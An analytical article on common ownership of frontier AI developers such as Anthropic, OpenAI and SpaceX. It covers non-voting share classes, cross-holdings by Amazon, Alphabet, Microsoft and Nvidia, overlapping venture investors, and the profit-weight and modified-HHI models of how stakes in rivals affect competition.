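# Common ownership of AI developers and its effects on competition and safety

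## Forms of shared ownership and who owns which AI developers

Common ownership means that one person, company, investment fund or state holds shares in two or more competing firms, whether or not it controls any of them. It is common among large listed companies because the same asset managers hold shares in most of them. Only a few companies, usually called frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Common ownership takes a less familiar form among AI developers because training costs so much that some of these companies have taken money from almost anyone able to supply it, including their own rivals and suppliers. By September 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), Anthropic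 had raised more than $130 billion from roughly 300 investors, and OpenAI more than $180 billion from roughly 230.

AI developers have many investors in common. An investor with money in two rivals gains less when one takes customers from the other. How much less depends on what the investor holds, and holdings in AI differ a great deal.

### Profits and votes

An ordinary share gives its owner a right to part of the company's profits and a vote on its affairs, mainly in electing directors. Company law lets a firm sell these two rights separately, and AI developers have done so on a very large scale.

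Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares in New York on 19 November 2026. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Class A share has one vote and a Class N share has none, but the two are identical apart from the rules on conversion. The holders of Class N shares are mainly Anthropic's strategic business partners. When a partner sells a Class N share to an unaffiliated buyer, it generally becomes a Class A share and gains a vote. The restriction therefore depends on who holds the share. Amazon cannot vote its Class N shares, but a pension fund that bought them from Amazon generally could. A holding that earns profits but carries no ordinary vote is called a non-voting stake.

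SpaceX, by contrast, has Class B shares with ten votes each, and Musk owns nearly all of them. The News International's *Tesla, SpaceX merger could create $3.5tn giant* puts Musk's holding at about 45% of the company and about 82% of the votes.

OpenAI is a third kind of case, because the power to choose its directors does not depend on the size of a shareholder's stake. Pritchard (2026) reports in *Who Owns ChatGPT?* that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit from which the company grew, holds 26% of the shares and Microsoft holds 27%. Only the Foundation appoints the board.

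Shareholders can also gain influence through board seats and contracts. Donald Harrison, who runs partnerships and corporate development at Google, has sat on SpaceX's board since 2015, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The seat gives Google knowledge and a voice but very little power, because Harrison is among the directors whom the Class B holders, in practice Musk, elect and can remove. Microsoft has an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, as The Decoder noted in *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise...* (2026). It holds that licence by agreement, so the licence does not depend on the size of its stake.

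An owner who can decide the policy of two or more developers has common control of them. Common control gives an owner much more power than common ownership does, and most holdings in AI fall well short of control.

### Parents, controlling persons, rivals and suppliers

Control is tightest where one parent company owns several developers outright. SpaceX became such a parent in 2026. Its merger with Musk's AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models, took effect on 2 February. In its prospectus, SpaceX accounted for the merger as a transaction between entities under common control, since Musk already controlled both companies. xAI's purchase of the social network X in March 2025 was also a transaction between entities under common control. SpaceX then bought Cursor, a start-up whose assistant helps programmers write and debug code. Bloomberg (2026) reported a price of $60 billion and a closing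 date of 14 August. The two companies had released a joint model, Grok 4.5, in July, while Cursor was still independent. Musk's AI business is now called SpaceXAI, and Cursor expects to use SpaceX's chips to build stronger models. SpaceX therefore owns two teams that build models, although Cursor is known for its coding tool rather than as a frontier developer.

A single person can also connect companies that stay legally separate. Musk is chief executive of both SpaceX and Tesla, the carmaker, which develops AI for driving and for robots. He runs both companies but has much less control over Tesla, where he holds roughly 20% of the shares. In October 2026, Musk told investors that independent directors of the two companies had formed committees to discuss a merger. According to Engadget's *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*, Musk's own votes will decide the matter at SpaceX,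 while at Tesla the deal needs the support of half of all shareholders, including those who do not vote. Musk has to stay out of the committees' talks because he has a conflict of interest. Ira Ehrenpreis sits on both boards, and both companies list him as an independent director.

Tesla also owns shares in SpaceX. It invested $2 billion in xAI, and that investment became SpaceX stock when xAI merged with SpaceX. As of May 2026, Tesla held nearly 19 million shares, or roughly 0.1% of the company, according to Asianet Newsable's *Two Mag-7 Giants Hold Stakes In SPCX As Alphabet Discloses $94B Position*. Tesla and SpaceX may themselves merge, and could announce a deal as early as December 2026 or possibly in early 2027, according to *SpaceX, Tesla merger talks progress, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), published in mid-November.

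A cross-holding is a stake that an AI developer or its parent holds in a competing developer. Alphabet, Google's parent, is the clearest case. It owns all of Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude, and 13.7% of Anthropic. Alphabet also has a cross-holding in SpaceX. Google invested about $900 million in SpaceX in 2015, when it was a rocket company, for reasons unrelated to AI. SpaceX's later merger with xAI made that investment a stake in a competitor of DeepMind.

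Suppliers also hold stakes in AI developers, and the largest supply several developers at once. Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power, Nvidia makes most of the chips, and all three own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. They earn money from these developers as both vendors and shareholders. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services over the next decade and $121 billion on Google's by 2033, according to Infobae, with a further $125 billion to $150 billion for Google's own AI chips from 2028. Amazon and Microsoft are hard to classify because they also train their own models. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, calls the big technology companies' stakes hedges on their internal AI work. That seems a fair description, since Amazon still profits from Claude if its own models fall behind.

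China has much the same pattern. Alibaba and Tencent both train large models and have invested in Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax, which are among the country's leading independent developers.

### How much of Anthropic do Amazon and Google own?

Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2026 gives the firmest ownership figures for any AI developer. Asianet Newsable reported that after the public offering and a simultaneous private share sale, Amazon would hold 14.7% of Anthropic's total stock and Google 13.7%. All of these shares are Class N, which carries no votes. Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares at a price fixed in advance. If it converted all of them, it would have about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.8% of the company.

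Amazon has not converted them all because it is subject to an ownership cap, which it chose not to waive. Infobae reports that the cap is 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. Google's 13.7% is below its cap, but Amazon's 14.7% exceeds its 12% cap if both percentages refer to the same total.

They probably do not. A company's shares can be counted in two ways: the shares now outstanding, or the "fully diluted" number, which adds shares that the company may have to issue later, for example to employees with options. On the first day of trading the stock closed at $97.17, and The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) valued the company at about $1.27 trillion on the outstanding shares and $1.75 trillion fully diluted. Dividing by the price gives about 13.1 billion shares on the first count and 18 billion on the second. Amazon has roughly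 1.92 billion shares, a figure from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*. That works out as follows:

- 1.92 ÷ 13.1 = 14.7% of the outstanding shares, the figure in the prospectus.
- 1.92 ÷ 18.0 = 10.7% of the fully diluted shares, which is below the cap.
- 3.48 ÷ (13.1 + 1.56) = 23.7%, close to the reported figure for full conversion, where 1.56 billion is the number of new shares that the remaining notes would create.

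Anthropic issued about 1.27 billion new shares in the offering and the private sale. Without them, Amazon would have held about 11.5% of the fully diluted total, roughly what one would expect if it had converted notes until it reached a 12% cap. This explanation removes the contradiction, but it is an inference because neither outlet gives the base on which the contract measures the cap.

The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the seven co-founders' combined holding at about 10%, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price of $83. That is about 1.8 billion shares, or 10% of the fully diluted total. Amazon's 14.7% is calculated from a smaller share count, so comparing the two percentages directly understates the founders' stake. The founders, Amazon and Google have nearly equal claims on Anthropic's profits, but only the founders' claim comes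 with control, which they and a trust hold through special classes of stock.

The cap limits the number of shares that Amazon holds today but does little to limit its financial interest in how Anthropic fares. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. With the stock near $97, a note that converts at $5 gains almost exactly as much as a share does when the price rises. The 23.8% figure is therefore a better measure of what Amazon stands to gain from Anthropic's success than 14.7%, which is too low.

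These stakes are large even for companies the size of Amazon and Alphabet. Asianet Newsable calculated that, at the price range before the offering, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about 5% of Amazon's market value, or 9% to 10% with the notes converted. Google's shares were worth about 4% of Alphabet's market value. Alphabet's shareholders still have far more at stake in Google's own business than in Anthropic.

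### OpenAI and SpaceX

Until OpenAI lists its shares, its ownership percentages rest partly on estimates. Microsoft held about 27% after the company's restructuring in October 2025, a figure that is still cited but out of date. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, as Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* reported. The new shares, worth about 14% of the company, reduce every existing holding by that proportion, which takes Microsoft's from 27% to 23%. Siegler reached the same figure by assuming that Microsoft bought little or nothing in the round. Microsoft did take part, for an undisclosed amount, so 23% may be slightly low. The later funding described in Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, would dilute earlier holders by less than 1%.

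SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, expects its total investment in OpenAI to reach $64.6 billion, for a stake of about 13%, according to Verdict's *OpenAI raises $110bn from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank ahead of IPO*. Nvidia invested $30 billion in the $110 billion round, and Siegler puts its total stake at around 4%.

Amazon's stake in OpenAI is the one most often overstated. Amazon promised OpenAI $50 billion, which would buy 5.9%, but provided only $15 billion at the start, worth about 1.8%. The Decoder reported that the other $35 billion would follow if OpenAI either went public or achieved "Artificial General Intelligence." OpenAI had not gone public by late November 2026, so about 1.8% is the safer estimate.

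Alphabet owned a little over 4% of SpaceX at 30 September 2026, based on the 555 million shares it reported, worth $83.7 billion, and the total of about 13.1 billion implied by SpaceX's prospectus for after its June listing. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX pèse 95 % du portefeuille boursier de Google* examines Alphabet's filing in detail. Bloomberg's *Alphabet Poised for $100 Billion Windfall on SpaceX Investment* (2026) reports a stake of 6.11% at the end of 2025, from a disclosure in Alaska. The percentage then fell because SpaceX issued new shares to xAI's owners and to the public. A figure of about 6% also appeared in the press in the summer, but it came from dividing the stake's value at the end of June by SpaceX's market value some weeks later, when the share price had fallen. Alphabet has under 1% of the votes because its shares carry one vote each and most of Musk's carry ten.

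Nvidia acquired its stake in SpaceX by investing in xAI before xAI and SpaceX merged, and it held 130.5 million SpaceX shares in September, according to AktienCheck's *Google und Nvidia besitzen SpaceX-Aktien für 103 Milliarden Dollar*. The stake is only about 1%, but it means the leading chip supplier owns part of three competing frontier developers.

### Holdings as of December 2026

The table gives the latest figure for each holding. Percentages are of outstanding shares unless otherwise noted, and those for OpenAI are estimates.

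| Owner | Company | Share of the company | Say in decisions | Date and source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Google DeepMind | 100% | Full control | Wholly owned |
| Alphabet | Anthropic | 13.7% | No vote | November 2026, Asianet Newsable |
| Alphabet | SpaceX | About 4% | Under 1% of votes; a Google executive on the board | September 2026, Tesla Mag; share count from SpaceX |
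| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7%; 23.8% if all notes converted | No vote | November 2026, Asianet Newsable |
| Amazon | OpenAI | About 1.8%; 5.9% if it pays in full | No control | March 2026, Siegler |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 23%, down from 27% | No control; the Foundation appoints the board | March 2026, Siegler |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | About 1.3%, before a further purchase in November | No control | March 2026, Siegler |
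| Nvidia | OpenAI | About 4% | No control | March 2026, Siegler |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | About 2.6%, before a further $10 billion purchase in November | No control; the November shares have no vote | March 2026, Siegler; purchase from Infobae |
| Nvidia | SpaceX | About 1% | Well under 1% of votes | September 2026, AktienCheck |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | About 13% | No control | February 2026, Verdict |
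| Elon Musk | SpaceX, with SpaceXAI and Cursor | About 45% | About 82% of votes | October 2026, The News International |
| Elon Musk | Tesla | About 20% | Chief executive; cannot carry a merger alone | October 2026, The News International |

It is rare for one owner to fully control several frontier developers, and none of the owners in the table does. Musk comes closest, with one frontier developer, a coding company absorbed into the same group, and a carmaker that trains AI for its own products. Alphabet controls one frontier developer and holds minority stakes in two others. Shared ownership is usually partial and mostly without voting rights.

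The November purchases in the table come from a private sale in which seven technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock at the offer price. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion, and Nvidia's purchase amounted to a little under 1% of the company. AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC shared the remaining $6 billion, so Microsoft can have added at most about half a percentage point to its stake. Nvidia and Microsoft both remain small shareholders. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* notes that Amazon and Alphabet are the only significant shareholders Anthropic names. The unnamed outside investors each hold less than 5%.

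### Funds that back several developers

The overlap is widest among the venture-capital firms, hedge funds and asset managers below that threshold. In June 2026 Wired compared the investor lists of OpenAI and Anthropic using data from PitchBook, which tracks private investments. According to NDTV's summary of the results, roughly 90 investors had put money into both companies, including Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund and Greylock. They made up almost 42% of OpenAI's backers and nearly a third of Anthropic's. Of the 31 investors that Anthropic named when it announced its latest funding round, at least 13 also had stakes in OpenAI. Many of the shared investors had backed xAI as well.

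Wired's 42% figure is probably too low, because private investments are hard to trace. More importantly, it counts investors rather than money, so a fund with $20 million in each company adds as much to it as a fund with billions in each. The figure shows how common it has become to invest in both companies, but not how much of either company the shared investors own.

Venture capital firms used to back only one company in a sector, partly because investors in private companies often see confidential accounts and plans. *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors*, a February 2026 report in the Los Angeles Times, described how this norm was breaking down. Sequoia had backed OpenAI since 2021 and was about to invest in Anthropic. Altimeter Capital, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, was preparing to invest more than $200 million in Anthropic. MGX, an Abu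 Dhabi investor, was in talks to add Anthropic to its holdings in OpenAI and xAI. Iconiq, which had invested in Anthropic, acquired OpenAI stock more or less by accident when OpenAI bought Statsig, another company in Iconiq's portfolio.

Two things seem to have led investors to abandon the old rule against backing rivals. The developers needed more money than loyal investors could provide, and the funds had grown too large to stay out of either company. Kyle Stanford of PitchBook made the second point to Wired, and added that companies now stay private longer and raise more money while private.

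Investors also argued that OpenAI and Anthropic hardly competed, because OpenAI sold mainly to consumers and Anthropic to software developers. That view may once have been reasonable, but it was already weak by February 2026, when OpenAI was promoting its own tool for programmers and Claude was attracting consumers. Altimeter's founder, Brad Gerstner, argued more bluntly that good companies "win or lose on the field" whoever owns them.

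Founders worry most that shared investors will leak information to rivals. Michael Torosian, a lawyer at Baker Botts, told the newspaper that an investor in two rivals creates a structural risk that information will pass between them. Investment firms usually respond by having separate partners handle each investment, with a barrier between them. The risk is also smaller because OpenAI gives certain financial data only to backers who invest above a set amount, so many of the 90 shared investors may see little. But the barriers depend on the firm. Andreessen Horowitz already owned part of Ambience Healthcare when its growth fund invested in a competitor, Abridge, which makes software for taking medical notes. The growth fund invested without the approval of the firm's own healthcare fund, and Ben Horowitz, a co-founder, had to reassure Ambience afterwards.

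Some investors have kept to the old norm of not backing competitors. Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital have backed OpenAI but not Anthropic, while Menlo Ventures and General Catalyst have done the reverse.

The stock-market listings of 2026 open another route to shared ownership, one that no norm has ever restrained. Anyone can now buy shares in both SpaceX and Anthropic, and large asset managers tend to buy small stakes in companies across the market. BlackRock held 51 million SpaceX shares at the end of June, according to Outlook Business' *Alphabet's 2015 SpaceX Bet Now Worth $94 Bn, Tops Institutional Holders List*. That is about 0.4% of the company. BlackRock's funds are also among the largest shareholders of Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon.

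## How a stake in a rival changes a firm's incentives

Economists usually assume that a firm maximises its own profit, because its shareholders would withdraw their money from managers who did otherwise. A shareholder that also owns part of a rival has slightly different interests, because it bears part of the rival's losses. In *Common Ownership in America*, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson trace the standard model of these incentives to a 1984 working paper by Julio Rotemberg. Timothy Bresnahan and Steven Salop used the same reasoning in 1986 to study joint ventures, and Daniel O'Brien and Salop gave the model its present form in 2000.

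### The profit weight

The model rests on two assumptions. An investor earns a share of the profits of every company in its portfolio, and a firm's managers maximise a weighted average of what their investors earn, with more weight on the more influential ones. The managers of firm i then maximise

π_i + κ_ij × π_j, where κ_ij = (Σ_s γ_is β_js) / (Σ_s γ_is β_is)

with one κ term for each rival j. The symbols mean the following:

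- π_i and π_j are the profits of the two firms.
- β_is is the fraction of firm i's profit that goes to owner s, and β_js is the fraction of firm j's profit that goes to the same owner.
- γ_is is owner s's share of control over firm i, meaning how far the managers of i take that owner's interests into account.
- Σ_s is an instruction to add up over all the owners.
- κ_ij, the profit weight, is the value that the managers of i place on a dollar of j's profit, compared with a dollar of their own.

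Owner s receives β_is π_i + β_js π_j. Multiplying this by the owner's share of control and summing over all owners gives a total with one coefficient on π_i and another on π_j. Dividing the total by the coefficient on π_i doesn't change which decision maximises it. Firm i's own profit then has a weight of one, and firm j's has a weight of κ_ij.

A firm that puts zero weight on a rival's profits maximizes only its own, as in the textbook model. With a weight of one, managers treat the rival as they would another division of their own company. The idea is much older than the model. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2020) note in *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership* that the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote of "coefficients of effective sympathy".

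Two firms can give each other's profit different weights. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026), a study of the lithium industry, gives an example. Company A owns a mine and half of a refinery, while company B owns the other half and all of a competing refinery. If A and B have equal control of the shared refinery, its managers give the competitor's profit a weight of (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1. The competitor's managers answer only to B, which gets half of the shared refinery's profit, so they give that refinery's profit a weight of 0.5. The formula also covers suppliers, and the shared refinery's managers give the mine's profit a weight of 1 because A owns the mine.

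The model fits AI developers only if "profit" means the long-run value of the firm. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year, mostly from accounting charges on its convertible notes. Its shareholders are paying for profits they expect later.

### Equal, unequal and silent stakes

Suppose one owner has full control of firms A and B and the same share of each firm's profits. Only the owner's interests count, so the formula reduces to the owner's share of one firm divided by its share of the other, and κ = 1 in both directions. The two firms act as if they had merged, whether the owner's share of each is 30% or 100%.

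The result changes when the owner controls both firms but has 40% of A's profits and only 20% of B's. When it runs B, it values a dollar of A's profit twice as much as a dollar of B's (0.40 / 0.20 = 2), and when it runs A, it values B's profit half as much as A's. Moving a dollar from B to A costs this owner 20 cents and brings in 40. B might sell A computing equipment below its market price, or lend A its engineers for nothing. Economists call such transfers tunnelling, and the owner gains from them as long as less than half the value is lost along the way. B's other owners bear 80 cents of every dollar that leaves, though company law gives them some remedies.

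The most common kind of holding in AI is a non-voting minority stake, such as Alphabet's 13.7% of Anthropic. Someone who owns 1% of Alphabet owns 0.137% of Anthropic through it, so the weight Alphabet places on Anthropic's profit, relative to its own, is 0.137. The stake gives Anthropic's managers no reason to care about Alphabet's profit, so Anthropic's weight on Alphabet's profit is zero.

A simple market with two firms shows the effect. The price is P = 1 − Q, where Q is the total quantity that both firms sell, production costs nothing, and each firm chooses its quantity while taking the other's as given. Economists call this Cournot competition. Without any stake, each firm sells 0.333 and the price is 0.333. Now let one firm hold a silent 13.7% of the other. Write h for the holder's quantity and a for the quantity of the firm it part-owns:

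- The holder maximises h(1 − h − a) + 0.137 × a(1 − h − a), which gives h = (1 − 1.137a) / 2.
- The part-owned firm maximises a(1 − h − a), which gives a = (1 − h) / 2.
- Solving the two together gives a = 1 / (3 − 0.137) = 0.349 and h = 0.863 / 2.863 = 0.301.
- The price is 1 − 0.349 − 0.301 = 0.349, after rounding.

The silent stake makes customers pay nearly 5% more. A full merger would raise the price to 0.5, an increase about ten times as large. The holder shrinks and the part-owned firm grows, because a holder without control can restrain only itself. This may surprise anyone who expects a large shareholder to hold its smaller rival back.

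In this example, the holder would be better off if it could ignore its stake. Its own profit falls from 0.111 to 0.105, and its share of the rival's profit brings the total to 0.122. It would have earned 0.126 if both firms had kept selling 0.333. The holder loses out because the rival sells more when the holder sells less. This result depends on firms competing over quantities. When firms set prices instead, a rival usually responds to a price rise by raising its own price, and the holder can gain. AI has elements of both, since developers commit to computing capacity years ahead but can change their prices at any time.

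Backus and his co-authors set out a different formula for price competition, in which the stake works like an extra cost. When a firm raises its price, some of the customers it loses go to the part-owned rival, and the firm gets part of the profit on them. Suppose that 30 of every 100 customers who leave Google's Gemini choose Claude, and that each brings Anthropic $10 a month in profit. Alphabet's stake then affects Gemini's price in the same way as an added cost of 0.137 × 0.30 × $10, or about 41 cents a month per customer. The switching rate and the profit per customer are invented, and a real estimate would require measuring both.

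Alphabet's lack of a vote in Anthropic matters a great deal. If Alphabet had full control of Anthropic but still owned only 13.7% of it, Anthropic's managers would value a dollar of Google's profit as much as about $7.30 of Anthropic's (1 / 0.137), because Alphabet would bear less than a seventh of any loss it imposed on Anthropic and keep all of the resulting gain to Google. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, found that partial ownership with control can harm customers more than a complete merger. A larger stake is therefore not always worse for competition, since a controlling owner with 13.7% has more reason to sacrifice the firm's profit than one with 100%.

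### What a stake adds to the concentration index

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percent. A market with four firms holding shares of 20%, 30%, 25% and 25% has an HHI of 400 + 900 + 625 + 625 = 2,550. Bresnahan and Salop's modified index (MHHI) adds a term for shared ownership.

The extra term comes straight from the profit weight. Under Cournot competition, firm i's profit margin, as a fraction of its price, is (s_i + Σ_j κ_ij s_j) / ε. Here s_i is the firm's market share, the sum covers its rivals, and ε is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. A firm with no interest in its rivals has a margin of s_i / ε. Multiplying each firm's margin by its market share and adding up over all firms gives the average margin in the market:

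average margin = (Σ_i s_i² + Σ_i Σ_j κ_ij s_i s_j) / ε

The first sum is the ordinary HHI. The second is the addition for shared ownership and covers every pair of different firms in both directions. With market shares in percent, if a firm with 20% of the market holds a silent 13.7% stake in a firm with 30% of the market, the addition is 0.137 × 20 × 30 = 82 points. A full merger sets both weights to one and adds 2 × 20 × 30 = 1,200 points. If the firm with the stake also controlled its rival, the addition at the same market shares would be 600 × (0.137 + 7.3), or about 4,460 points.

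The index is useful for comparing holdings but predicts prices poorly. It depends on market shares, and a stake changes those shares, as in the example where the holder shrank. It also assumes that all products are equally good substitutes for one another, which is doubtful for AI models. A developer's share also varies greatly depending on whether one counts users, revenue or only sales to programmers. Backus and colleagues showed that if firms actually compete on price, a researcher who compares prices with the modified index can find that common ownership raises or lowers prices when it does neither. They recommend studying the profit weights directly.

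### Do owners' interests reach managers?

Share registers and company filings show much of β, but nobody publishes γ, the weight managers give to each owner's interests. Backus and colleagues found little guidance on γ in research on corporate governance. Researchers can't work it out from prices either, because a listed company may have thousands of investors, each with its own weight, while its industry has only a handful of firms. Most researchers assume that control is proportional to ownership, so that γ = β.

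That assumption can give strange results. Suppose an index fund holds 7% of each of two rivals, and thousands of tiny shareholders own the rest. The tiny shareholders barely affect the result, because the formula multiplies each one's small share of profit by an equally small share of control. The weight each company puts on its rival's profit is therefore about (0.07 × 0.07) / (0.07 × 0.07) = 1, so the formula predicts that the two companies will behave as if they had merged, even though the fund has only 7% of the votes. If one company also has a founder who owns 10% of it and none of the rival, that company's weight drops to 0.0049 / (0.0049 + 0.01) = 0.33, although the fund's holdings are the same.

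Backus and colleagues calculated these weights for every pair of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Under proportional control, the average weight rose from just over 0.2 in 1980 to almost 0.7 in 2017, mainly because index investing had spread. If managers had acted on these weights, those at a typical large company would have valued a dollar of another's profit at nearly 70 cents, five times the weight that Alphabet's stake in Anthropic produces, and more than 10% of the companies would have been engaged in tunnelling by 2017. The three economists did not believe this, and thought it more likely that the owners' incentives fail to pass at some point from the investor to the fund manager to the people who run the company.

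O'Brien, who helped devise the formula, wrote in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2019) that the question of how ownership becomes control was unsettled. He also argued that the empirical studies behind the debate were only loosely connected to the theory. Economists still dispute whether common ownership has raised prices in practice.

Shareholders can influence a firm by voting on directors, mergers and executive pay. The larger ones also meet the managers, and a few have someone on the board. The best evidence comes from votes. Backus and colleagues cite 2008 work by Gregor Matvos and Michael Ostrovsky, who found that institutions with shares in both the buyer and the target tended to vote for a merger, sometimes even when it hurt the buyer's share price. So some investors vote with their whole portfolio in mind. But shareholders vote on mergers openly and one at a time,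 and they do not vote on everyday decisions such as the price of a chatbot subscription or the size of a training run.

It is much harder to establish what investors tell executives in private meetings. Hemphill and Kahan (2020), in *The Strategies of Anticompetitive Common Ownership*, reviewed the ways in which shared owners might soften competition and judged most of them implausible or unsupported by significant evidence. A fund manager who told executives to compete less aggressively with a rival would take a legal and reputational risk for a small reward. The only method they found both plausible and consistent with the evidence was "selective omission", in which an investor presses a company to make changes that benefit the whole portfolio but keeps quiet about changes that would help the company at its rivals' expense. Such omissions take little effort and are nearly impossible to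 detect.

Index funds gain the least when the companies they own compete less. According to The Sling, Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Scott Hirst argue that these funds charge such low fees that pressing companies to compete less would earn them no meaningful revenue. A fund with an annual fee of 0.05%, for example, collects only $50,000 more a year when its holdings rise in value by $100 million. The argument applies much less to a venture-capital firm, which typically keeps a substantial part of its investors' gains.

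In *The Causal Mechanisms of Horizontal Shareholding* (2019), the legal scholar Einer Elhauge objected to critics who wanted definitive proof of a mechanism before regulators acted. Elhauge thought there was already ample evidence that common shareholders influence companies. The objection seems right in principle, since one can know that something causes harm before knowing how. But the case for acting then depends entirely on the evidence of harm, which is disputed.

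The best-developed answer to the sceptics concerns executive pay. In *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2023) model a firm whose owners design the chief executive's contract. Strong rewards for performance lead the executive to work harder at cutting costs, and lower costs lead the firm to cut its prices, which hurts its rivals. An owner with shares in those rivals therefore gains less from strong rewards and settles for weaker ones. This requires nothing unusual of the owner, since the largest shareholders, often funds and other asset managers, have the most influence when executive pay comes to a vote, according to IESE Insight.

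This mechanism answers the objection that diversified investors neither know nor direct what happens to individual products. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, asked how a signal in top managers' pay could affect the employees who set prices. In the model of Antón and his co-authors, the chief executive has less reason to reduce costs, and those employees set the most profitable price given the higher costs that result. Nobody inside the company has to know who its shareholders are. Customers pay more because the firm is less efficient, so a study that looked only for wider profit margins could miss the effect.

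Antón and colleagues also tested the link between ownership and pay. They found that the chief executive's wealth was 10.5% less sensitive to the firm's performance at the 75th percentile of common ownership than at the 25th. Because common ownership might reflect something else about a firm that affects pay, they also looked at companies already in the S&P 500 when a competitor joined the index. Index funds then had to buy more of the competitor, while the first company's own shareholders stayed the same. Its chief executive's pay gradually became less sensitive to performance. This second test is more convincing because it isolates the change in what the shareholders own elsewhere. It is good evidence that shareholders' portfolios affect pay, but weaker evidence on whether a difference of this size makes executives work less hard, and it covers only explicit financial rewards.

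The pay mechanism probably matters little at Anthropic or SpaceX. Anthropic's co-founders and Musk own so much of their companies that a pay committee could do little to weaken their interest in success. The mechanism could matter more at the large listed companies run by professional managers.

Most of this debate is about investment funds, which have to influence a firm's managers from outside. A cross-holding avoids much of that difficulty because the competing company owns the stake itself. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* reported that Amazon booked a pretax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025. Microsoft deducted $3.1 billion from its net income that quarter for its share of OpenAI's losses. By the time of Anthropic's listing, each $1 rise in its share price added about $1.8 billion to the value of Google's stake,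 according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Alphabet's senior executives almost certainly know this. But the people who set Gemini's prices may well have targets that concern only Gemini, and if so the stake will affect their decisions less than a weight of 0.137 on Anthropic's profits implies.

### Which case each AI holding resembles

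The table applies the formula to the main holdings, assuming that the managers in the first column act fully on the interest described.

| Who decides | Whose profit they weigh | Profit weight | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, running SpaceXAI | Cursor | 1 | Equal stakes with control |
| Musk, running Tesla | SpaceX | Up to 2.25 | Unequal stakes with control |
| Musk, running SpaceX | Tesla | Up to 0.44 | Unequal stakes with control |
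| Amazon | Anthropic | 0.15, or 0.24 with all notes converted | Silent stake |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 0.23 | Close to a silent stake |
| Alphabet | Anthropic | 0.137 | Silent stake |
| Alphabet | SpaceX | About 0.04 | Close to a silent stake, with a board seat |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | About 0.04 | Supplier's stake |
| Anthropic | Alphabet or Amazon | 0 from their stakes | Part-owned firm |

Amazon's stake in Anthropic is almost entirely silent. NDTV Profit reported that Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer at board meetings. The weights for Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft understate their interest in the developers they part-own, because all three also earn money as suppliers. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through its relationships with the three companies' cloud businesses. A supplier gains when its customer sells more, even if the customer makes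 no profit, so Google has another reason to tolerate losing some business to Claude.

Under this formula, the roughly 90 investors that have backed both OpenAI and Anthropic hardly change either company's incentives, because the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders and a trust control Anthropic. The founders' wealth is tied to Anthropic itself, and the Foundation may have aims that a model of profit leaves out.

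Even one such independent competitor can make a large difference. Backus and colleagues simulated a market of eight firms in which the profit weights rose as they had in the S&P 500 between 1980 and 2017. Profits more than tripled. When one of the eight had an owner with no stake in the others, profits rose by only about 70%, because that firm kept competing hard and the rest had to respond. This suggests that Alphabet's restraint towards Anthropic would raise prices little while OpenAI remained free to undercut them both. The profit weights also affect how much each developer spends on developing AI carefully, and there a competitor that ignores the others' losses may be less desirable.

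Tesla's weight on SpaceX depends almost entirely on who influences Tesla's board. Musk has about 45% of SpaceX's profits and 20% of Tesla's, so the weight is 0.45 / 0.20 = 2.25 if Tesla's directors consider only his interests. The same shareholdings give a weight of (0.2 × 0.45) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), or 0.13, if the directors treat the other shareholders as a single group with 80% of the control and no SpaceX shares. This is close to Alphabet's weight on Anthropic.

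If Tesla and SpaceX merged, there would be no reason to move value between them afterward, because each shareholder would own the same fraction of one business as of the other. The terms of the merger would be the last chance to do so. For every $1 billion in value that the terms moved from Tesla's owners to SpaceX's, Musk would gain $450 million on his SpaceX shares and lose $200 million on his Tesla shares.

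## Effects on prices, entry and access to computing power

Economists have looked for effects of common ownership mainly in industries with long public records of prices and shareholders. The best-known evidence comes from American airlines, whose largest shareholders include many of the same investment funds. This evidence applies only indirectly to AI, where competitors and suppliers hold the most important stakes.

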